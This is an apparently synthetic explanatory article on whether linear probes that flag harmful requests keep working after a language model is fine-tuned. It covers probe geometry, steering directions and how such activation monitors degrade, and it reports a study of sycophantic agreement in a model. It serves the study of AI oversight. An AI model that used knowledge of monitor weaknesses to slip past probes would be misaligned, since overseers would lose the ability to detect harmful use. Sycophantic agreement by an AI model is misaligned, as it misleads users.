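# Fine-tuning and the activation directions that probes read

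## Background: layers, probes and fine-tuning

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Fine-tuning is any further training after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which determine its activations. A probe fitted before fine-tuning therefore receives different activations for the same text afterwards, and may be less accurate.

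An auditor with access to a model's internals might train a probe on the base model, the version that comes straight out of pretraining, to flag harmful requests. Some months later, the developer releases a fine-tuned successor. If the auditor can't reuse the old probe, they have to collect labelled prompts, run them through the successor and train a new probe at every release. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studies this case for four base models, each of which had at least two successors within months. Whether reuse is safe depends partly on geometry. An activation vector has thousands of dimensions, but the probe's output depends on only one direction in that space. Fine-tuning could therefore change activations a lot without affecting the output, but even a small change along that direction could ruin it.

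### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of a few dozen layers with the same design (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). For every token the model carries one vector up through the stack. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that vocabulary entry. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + o^{(\ell)}$$

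Layer $\ell$ adds its output $o^{(\ell)}$ to the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ that enters it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer cancels it. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B. A probe usually takes the vector at one chosen layer as input.

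Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each token separately. In both blocks, some weight matrices take the stream as input, a non-linear step follows, and a last matrix adds the result to the stream. A write direction is a direction along which that last matrix adds its output.

Since the stream is a sum, any weighted sum of its entries splits into one contribution per layer. For a fixed vector $w$ and a stream that has passed through $L$ layers,

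$$w \cdot h^{(L)} = w \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} w \cdot o^{(\ell)}$$

and a layer contributes only through the part of its output that lies along $w$.

The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect entry 700 in one model to correspond to entry 700 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the base model's weights, and so from its coordinates.

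### What a weight matrix reads and writes

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. The individual entries of $W$ say little about what it does. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is more informative. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where the $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the $u_i$ likewise, and the $\sigma_i$ are non-negative numbers in decreasing order. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, describe each piece as a route through the matrix. The right singular vector $v_i$ is an input direction that the matrix reads, the left singular vector $u_i$ is the output direction it writes in response, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain.

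Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ maps the input $v_1 = (0.6,\, 0.8)$ to $(10,\, 0)$, which is ten times $u_1 = (1,\, 0)$. It maps $v_2 = (-0.8,\, 0.6)$ to $(0,\, 5)$, which is five times $u_2 = (0,\, 1)$. These two routes, with gains 10 and 5, determine the output for every other input. For example, the vector $(1,\, 0)$ has a component of 0.6 along $v_1$ and $-0.8$ along $v_2$, so its output is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ along $u_1$ and $-0.8 \times 5 = -4$ along $u_2$, which matches the first column of $W$.

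Real weight matrices have thousands of routes. The input and output directions with the largest gains are the matrix's principal directions. If the matrix is not square, its longer side also has directions that are not part of any route.

Fine-tuning replaces the original matrix $W_0$ with a new one $W_1$, and the difference $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$ is the weight update. Qi and colleagues express $\Delta W$ in the singular vectors of $W_0$, which separates two possible effects of training. Training might change a gain, say from 10 to 12 in the example, or it might connect an old input direction to a different output direction, so that an input along $v_1$ now also produces output along $u_2$.

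### Linear probes and AUC

To build a probe, the auditor collects prompts with labels ("safe" or "unsafe"), runs each one through the model, records the residual-stream vector $x$ at one layer, and fits a logistic regression. The probe has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and its score for a prompt is

$$s = w \cdot x + b.$$

The function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into an estimated probability of "unsafe". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, so a confident mistake has a high cross-entropy. To use the probe as a filter, the auditor picks a threshold and flags every prompt whose score exceeds it.

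The score depends on $x$ only through its component along $w$, the probe's read direction. Moving $x$ any distance at right angles to $w$ does not change the score.

Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Several of the tested probes include non-linear steps, so they don't read a single direction as linear probes do.

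A simpler method, which needs no optimisation, uses the mean difference as the direction. This is the average activation of the unsafe prompts minus the average activation of the safe ones, and it generally differs from the trained $w$. The direction that detects a concept best also need not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this for truthfulness and sentiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

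A weighted sum can extract useful information from a deep non-linear network, which is a little surprising. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this follows from the architecture. Parts of a transformer pass information on through purely linear steps, and if the model itself extracts a feature with a weighted sum, the information about that feature must lie along fixed directions in every context. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't cover properties that the model never extracts linearly, which may include harmfulness. When Saurez et al. trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with a non-linear output stage in place of the usual linear one, the model reached about 95% accuracy in some runs while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Whether a probe works on a given property therefore has to be measured.

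The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If three unsafe prompts score 3, 2 and 0, and two safe prompts score 1 and $-1$, the unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, even though a filter with its threshold at zero would now flag every prompt.

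Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in both classes (how to kill a Python process, how to kill a person). On kinds of prompt absent from the training data, the probes reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on the four base models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. This gap is the evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary. On a second benchmark, by other authors, the gap shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, so the evidence there is much weaker.

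### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A base model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a base model given one quiz question may well produce another, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model through several rounds of further training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts these into supervised fine-tuning, tuning on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many chat models have gone through more than one kind of training, so a successor's $\Delta W$ often mixes the effects of different methods.

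**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example answers. At each token of an example, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make that token more likely. The program then changes the weights slightly in that direction. Over many examples, these changes add up to $\Delta W$. Unless the developer freezes part of the model, every entry of every matrix can change.

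**Distillation** takes its training signal from another model, the teacher, which is usually stronger. In the version that matters most for probes, the developer has the teacher write out answers and then runs ordinary SFT on them, so the weights change by the same rule and only the origin of the text differs. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models like this, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama base models on 800,000 samples that it had curated with its large model DeepSeek-R1. (Other versions train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat as part of the same family.)

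**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains a model on its own attempts at problems instead of on example answers. A program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing its final number with the correct one or by running tests. The gradient step then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that replaced the learned reward model of earlier reinforcement learning with such a check. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. If those attempts all succeed or all fail, the problem contributes nothing to the weight update. As in full SFT, all the matrices may change.

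**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** is a restriction on $\Delta W$ that developers can combine with any of these methods. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

$$W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 16, then $A$ is 16 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 16. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, against nearly 17 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the developer can add $BA$ (times a fixed scaling constant) to $W_0$ and discard $A$ and $B$. For any input $x$, $BAx$ is a combination of the 16 columns of $B$, so the update can change the matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which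 LoRA left models closer to their pretrained behaviour than full fine-tuning did, so findings about one method may not apply to the other.

### The matrix, the probe and the map between models

Work on this question involves three linear objects that are easy to confuse. The weight matrix $W$ is part of the model. It turns a vector into another vector, and fine-tuning changes it. The probe $w$ sits outside the model and turns a vector into a single number, and fine-tuning leaves it alone. A map between models takes the activations of model A and estimates the activations of model B on the same text:

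$$h_B \approx M h_A + c.$$

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits such maps between smaller and larger models of one family by minimising the squared error of the estimate. Fitting a map requires text but no labels, so it takes less work than training a new probe.

With a map running the other way, from B back to A, one can apply A's probe to model B. Convert B's activation into A's coordinates and take the score there:

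$$w_A \cdot (M_{B\to A}\, h_B + c') = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The carried probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$. Sadeghi and Becker used this rule to carry probes between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The carried probes reached 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe.

An auditor who applies an old probe unchanged to a fine-tuned successor is using the simplest map, the identity, where $M$ leaves every vector as it is and $c$ is zero. This is a reasonable first guess for a base model and its own fine-tune because they share a starting point, though it would not work between unrelated models. The guess may still be wrong, as may any base-fitted map, meaning any linear rule that someone fits before fine-tuning and applies afterwards.

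The two-by-two matrix shows what the guess depends on. Let it write straight into a two-dimensional stream, and let the probe have $w = (0,\, 1)$, so that it reads only the second coordinate. For the input $(0.6,\, 0.8)$ the matrix writes $(10,\, 0)$. Now compare two updates,

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

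$\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ contain the same numbers and have the same size. $\Delta W$ changes the output to $(12,\, 0)$ and leaves the probe's score unchanged, while $\Delta W'$ changes the output to $(10,\, 2)$ and raises the score by 2. In a full transformer, even $\Delta W$ might eventually affect the probe's score, because later layers take the altered stream as input and may turn a change in the first coordinate into one in the second.

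## The direction a probe reads and the direction a concept moves along

The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ (the unsafe average minus the safe average) points from the safe prompts to the unsafe ones. The weight vector $w$ of the best probe can point in a very different direction, so moving an activation along $w$ does not necessarily make it "more harmful".

Brain researchers met this problem before language-model researchers did. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) addressed the practice of training linear classifiers on brain recordings and treating the large weights as a map of where a mental process happens. Their simplest counterexample has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting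 channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights $(1,\,-1)$. These weights are equally large, although the signal never appears in channel 2, so a surgeon who relied on them to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, and they call the vector of the signal's strengths in each channel its pattern. In the example the filter is $(1,\,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,\,0)$. A filter has to pass the signal and also cancel everything else, and the cancelling pulls it away from the pattern. They prove that each filter has exactly one matching pattern, provided that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the filter's output. For a single filter $w$ the pattern is

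$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data, which records how strongly each entry varies and which entries vary together. The weights alone therefore don't determine the pattern. One also needs the activations.

In a language model, much of the disturbance comes from other features of the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the text and $a_j$ is its representation vector. A probe for feature $i$ has its own vector $b_i$ and returns

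$$b_i \cdot \sum_j z_j a_j = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The probe is accurate if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to 0 for every other feature. The representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other, and $b_i$ doesn't have to be parallel to $a_i$. If "cat" has the representation vector $(1,\,0)$ and "happy" has $(1,\,1)$, the perfect cat probe is $(1,\,-1)$, as in the heartbeat example. A layer that adds the cat feature to the residual stream writes along $(1,\,0)$, while the probe reads along $(1,\,-1)$.

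Garg and colleagues also show that recovering features with linear probes requires more dimensions than recovering them with non-linear procedures. If a text activates at most $k$ of $m$ possible features, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly like $k\log(m/k)$ for non-linear recovery, but nearly with the square of $k$ for linear probes. A model could therefore store a feature along a fixed direction that no linear probe can read accurately.

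### The Fisher discriminant in two dimensions

Activations of one class scatter around their average. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, the covariance matrix of this scatter averaged over the two classes. The Fisher discriminant is the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The Fisher discriminant direction $w$ maximises $(w\cdot\Delta\mu)^2 / (w^\top \Sigma\, w)$, the squared gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUC, and logistic regression converges to the same direction with unlimited data. Probes are usually trained on fewer examples than there are dimensions, so a logistic probe can learn a somewhat different direction.

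Haufe and colleagues give a numerical example that one can check by hand. Relabelled for the harmfulness probe, the unsafe prompts average $(1.5,\,0)$, the safe prompts average $(-1.5,\,0)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ only in the first coordinate. The determinant of $\Sigma$ is 0.063, so

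$$w = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best probe puts twice as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, although the second by itself carries no information about the class. This probe points 63° away from $\Delta\mu$. The second coordinate helps because its noise is negatively correlated with the noise in the first, as the negative entry in $\Sigma$ shows. When noise raises the first coordinate of a safe prompt, the second tends to be low, so adding twice the second removes much of the error.

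The Fisher discriminant separates the classes much better than the probe that uses $\Delta\mu$. Scores along $(1,\,0)$, the direction of $\Delta\mu$, have class averages 3 apart and a standard deviation of 1.01 within each class, which for Gaussian classes gives an AUC of 0.982. Scores along $(1,\,2)$, the Fisher direction, also have averages 3 apart, but their standard deviation is only 0.65, so the AUC rises to 0.9995. Given pairs of examples with one from each class, the $\Delta\mu$ probe misranks about one pair in 56, and the Fisher discriminant about one in 1,900.

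The pattern formula leads back from $w$ to $\Delta\mu$. With equally many prompts in each class, the covariance of all activations together is $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \tfrac14 \Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$, and

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is parallel to $\Delta\mu$. This holds for any Fisher discriminant. The filter and the pattern point the same way only if $\Delta\mu$ happens to be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, for example if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

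All directions at right angles to $w$ form the probe's null space. In the example this is the line through $(2,\,-1)$. In Llama-3.1-8B it takes up 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Movement within it leaves the score unchanged but may still matter for the concept. Four possible shifts of an activation in the example, scored with $w = (1,\,2)$, make the difference visible:

| Shift | Change in score | Cosine with $w$ | Cosine with $\Delta\mu$ |
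|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,\,0)$, along $\Delta\mu$ | +3 | 0.45 | 1 |
| $(0.6,\,1.2)$, along $w$ | +3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| $(0,\,1.5)$, at right angles to $\Delta\mu$ | +3 | 0.89 | 0 |
| $(2,\,-1)$, in the null space | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

The shift $(2,\,-1)$ covers two thirds of the distance between the class means along $\Delta\mu$ without changing the probe's score. The shift $(0,\,1.5)$ is perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$, but it gives an average safe prompt the score of an average unsafe one.

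### Which direction detects and which direction steers

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Earlier comparisons had mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole family of directions between the two. They couldn't use the Fisher discriminant itself, because $\Sigma$ has thousands of rows and they estimated it from fewer examples than that, so it had no inverse. They added a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

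$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The noise correlations have their full effect on $w_\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small and very little when $\lambda$ is very large, where $w_\lambda$ approaches the direction of the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. $\lambda$ is expressed in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau$ is 0.585, and $w_\lambda$ is 63° from $\Delta\mu$ at $\lambda = 0$, 22° at $\lambda = \tau$ and 3° at $\lambda = 10\tau$.

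They used each direction both as a probe and for steering. They did this for truthfulness, with true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and for sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. To test the direction as a probe, they used it to score held-out texts and recorded the AUC. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model ran, and recorded how far its output shifted toward true answers or positive words.

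A stronger push has a stronger effect along almost any direction, so if all pushes were the same size, a direction could score better merely because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects. They measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). They then compared all directions at the same small value, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats. This equalises the damage on neutral text but not necessarily on the task itself.

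Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where AUCs were 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, they fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the model's preference only 21–64% as far as $\Delta\mu$ did for the same side effect.

A simple calculation accounts for most of this. Suppose only the component of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour. The steering effect of $w_\lambda$ should then be proportional to its cosine with $\Delta\mu$, times the strength the budget allows. Across the 14 directions tested, the predicted and measured effects had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. At the probe end of the family, the cosine with $\Delta\mu$ was only 0.25 to 0.46, or angles of roughly 63° to 75°, so the two-dimensional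 example does not exaggerate the angle.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay further toward $\Delta\mu$ than the best probing directions. Their rule allowed some overlap between the two ranges, but 55 of the 59 had none. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered the model. The 60 combinations come from only three models, all instruction-tuned, so they are far from 60 independent confirmations. Still, the separation also held when the probes and the steering used the same texts.

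The exact best steering direction is less certain. An intermediate direction initially steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The evidence that the best steering direction is closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probing direction is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of $\lambda$.

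### Different rules for carrying them to another model

The difference between $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ also affects how to translate them into another model's coordinates. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the forward map. Moving $h_A$ by $\delta$ moves the estimate of $h_B$ by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, because the offset cancels. A probe instead goes through the transpose of the reverse map, by the rule in the background section.

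Suppose model B is identical to the two-dimensional example except that its second coordinate is twice as large. The mean difference stays at $(3,\,0)$, but the probe $(1,\,2)$ has to become $(1,\,1)$ because the doubled coordinate needs half the weight. Transforming the probe as if it were a displacement would instead give $(1,\,4)$ and lower the AUC from 0.9995 to 0.81. The rules for transforming probes and displacements agree only for maps that preserve lengths and angles. The identity is such a map, so an auditor who reuses an old vector unchanged doesn't have to choose between the rules, but an auditor who fits a map does.

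Sadeghi and Becker transferred both kinds of vector between their three models, which gave six ordered pairs for each of two concepts, or 12 cases in total. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of above-chance AUC. The transferred mean differences achieved 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, and in 11 of the 12 cases this share was smaller than the probe's.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison within models. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance. The two percentages also measure different things, and an AUC near its ceiling can barely fall even when much of the separation is lost. The gap between average scores, measured in standard deviations, has no such ceiling. The carried probes kept 65–79% of that gap, which was still more than steering kept in nine of the twelve cases. Part of the steering loss may come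 from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral text used to train them. These results are all for unrelated models. How well steering vectors carry over from a base model to its own fine-tune, where the coordinates have a common origin, is a separate empirical question.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the direction used to read a concept and the direction used to steer it correspond exactly.

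Park and colleagues work at the model's last step, where the model has turned the text so far into a vector $h$. Each vocabulary word $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$, and the probability of $y$ as the next word is proportional to $\exp(h\cdot\gamma(y))$. A concept is something that pairs of words differ in, as king and queen or man and woman differ in gender. Suppose differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ all point along one direction $\bar\gamma$. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are then proportional to $h\cdot\bar\gamma$, so the concept can be read along $\bar\gamma$. The steering direction $\bar h$ comes from pairs of contexts, such as one beginning "He is the monarch" and another beginning "She is the monarch". Adding $\bar h$ to $h$ changes the odds for gender but not for any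 concept that can vary independently of it, such as whether the word is English or French. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable.

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary one is $u\cdot v$, and any suitable matrix $M$ gives another, $u^\top M v$. A causal inner product is one under which the reading directions of causally separable concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues prove that for such an $M$, up to scale,

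$$\bar h = M\bar\gamma.$$

In their experiments on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters they use $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse covariance of the word vectors.

The theorem establishes a correspondence between the two vectors, but they can point in different directions in the model's ordinary coordinates and align only after a change of coordinates. The same is true of $w$ and $\Delta\mu$. If we rescale the two-dimensional example so that the within-class noise is equal in all directions, the Fisher discriminant $w$ points along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. The theorem is therefore compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results, which concern the ordinary coordinates.

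It also requires every concept to have enough causally separable partners to span the whole space together with it, which means thousands of them. The formula for $M$ further assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Even then, it leaves one free scale per dimension, and Park and colleagues set these all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. Their concepts show up in single output words, whereas the harmfulness of a request doesn't come down to a choice between two words. An auditor's probe also usually reads a middle layer rather than the last step. Finally, the direction $\bar\gamma$ differs from what a trained probe finds. If French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a gender probe could exploit that correlation, which $\bar\gamma$ would not use.

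The theorem is better understood as describing an ideal case. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses it this way, as a set of assumptions under which steering would have no unintended effects. Many researchers assume linearity without testing it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors.

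### Readable without being controllable

Three studies from 2026 found properties that a probe could read but that steering either did not control or did not control selectively. The studies steered along different vectors, which affects what one can conclude from them.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters through eight checkpoints of pretraining. In every model, probes read the target variable with an AUC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. Xun also added the probe's own direction to the activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this moved the answers no more than random directions did. In four others, all from early checkpoints, it moved them the wrong way, and in one it helped.

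Xun's result shows that a near-perfect AUC is no evidence that pushing along $w$ will change anything, but it doesn't show that the variable had no influence on the output. Xun pushed along $w$, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be a poor steering direction for truthfulness even in finished models. The test is little evidence of what a push along $\Delta\mu$ would have done. A variable that is almost perfectly readable after less than 1% of training may also be a surface property of the prompt that the model has not yet learned to use.

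In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mean difference, the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Buchan counted agreement as sycophantic when the model agreed with both sides of a question, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied clearly different subspaces, yet the steering vector had equal components along both. This isn't surprising, since a vector built from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing need not distinguish between two kinds of agreement. A mean difference steers toward whatever separates the two groups used to compute it, which may be broader than the concept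 it is named after.

In the third case, the property may be one that steering cannot produce. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic problems, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. Some of this reflects question difficulty, but the probe also picked the correct one of two answers to the same question 74% of the time. Steering along directions taken from probes did not improve the answers, and neither did anything else Kirin tried. Kirin compares the probe to a fuel gauge, because moving the needle does not fill the tank.

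### What "the direction the probe predicts" can mean

Suppose a researcher fits a harmfulness probe on a base model and forecasts that fine-tuning will move activations "in the direction the probe predicts". This could mean either that activations will move along $w$ or that safe prompts will shift toward the average unsafe prompt, along $\Delta\mu$.

Whether a shift is compared with $w$ or $\Delta\mu$ changes how to interpret the result. In the two-dimensional example, a shift exactly along $\Delta\mu$ has a cosine of 0.45 with $w$. A researcher who compared the shift only with $w$ might conclude that fine-tuning had largely missed the concept, even though it had moved activations straight from one class toward the other. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the cosine between $\Delta\mu$ and $w$ was between 0.25 and 0.46, so a measured cosine of 0.3 with a probe's weight vector could be about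 the highest a pure class shift would produce. The same ambiguity arises when researchers combine several directions into a subspace, such as one for a model's persona, and compare it with weight updates.

For an auditor who wants to reuse an old probe, the relevant vector is $w$, because a shift $\delta$ changes the score by exactly $w\cdot\delta$. The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ probably predicts changes in behaviour better, but it is not a pure concept direction either. Gemma's mean difference contained a large component that neither helped detection nor changed the model's behaviour.

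## What it means for a probe to still hold after fine-tuning

An auditor who reports that an old probe "still works" on a fine-tuned model could mean any of four things, and each needs its own check.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The old probe still ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones | AUC on labelled prompts |
| Its old threshold still gives the old error rates | Share of known safe and known unsafe prompts that it flags |
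| It is nearly as good as a new probe | AUC of a probe trained on the fine-tuned model, on the same held-out prompts |
| Its score still measures the same property, and the model still uses that property | New kinds of prompt, and experiments that change the activations |

Some tests judge old probes only by how well they rank prompts. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes reuse as an implicit contract that the representation a probe reads stays stable when the model changes. It counts a probe as stale if its AUC, which measures only ranking, falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. A probe that meets neither criterion can still flag half of all safe prompts.

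### What a rotation costs

Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds of the same size. The noise is then equally strong in every direction, so the best probe $w$ points along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. Let $d'$ be the distance between the two average scores, in units of the standard deviation within a class. If we draw one unsafe and one safe prompt at random, the difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, because the two variances of 1 add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

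$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to $d' = \sqrt2 \times 1.28 \approx 1.81$.

Now let fine-tuning apply a rotation $R$ to all activations, about the midpoint between the clouds. Measured from that midpoint, the old probe gives a rotated activation the score

$$w\cdot(Rx) = (R^\top w)\cdot x,$$

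so using the old probe on the new model is the same as using a probe turned by some angle $\theta$ on the base model. Along the turned direction the clouds are only $\cos\theta$ times as far apart, while the noise is as strong as before. The separation therefore falls to $d'\cos\theta$. A rotation of 30° reduces it from 1.81 to 1.57 and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. At 10° the loss is less than 0.004, at 60° the AUC is 0.74, and at 90° the probe is guessing.

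If $R$ rotates only the directions orthogonal to $w$ (the probe's null space), then $R^\top w = w$ and every prompt keeps exactly its old score, however much $R$ mixes those directions.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the angle between the old and new mean differences is a poor guide to whether a probe still holds. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, $w = (1,\,2)$ and $\Delta\mu = (3,\,0)$. If fine-tuning changes the mean difference to $(1,\,1)$ and leaves the noise fixed, the direction rotates by 45°, but the gap between the average scores is still 3 and the AUC is still 0.9995, because the change, $(-2,\,1)$, lies in the probe's null space. If fine-tuning instead changes the mean difference to $(2.7,\,-1.35)$, with the same noise, the direction rotates by only 27°, but the gap falls to zero and the AUC to 0.5.

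In the models that Sadeghi and Becker measured, most of the length of $\Delta\mu$ lay in the null space, where its direction is unconstrained. This may partly explain Tsatsos's finding that old probes kept more than a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the available separation in all four distilled models.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

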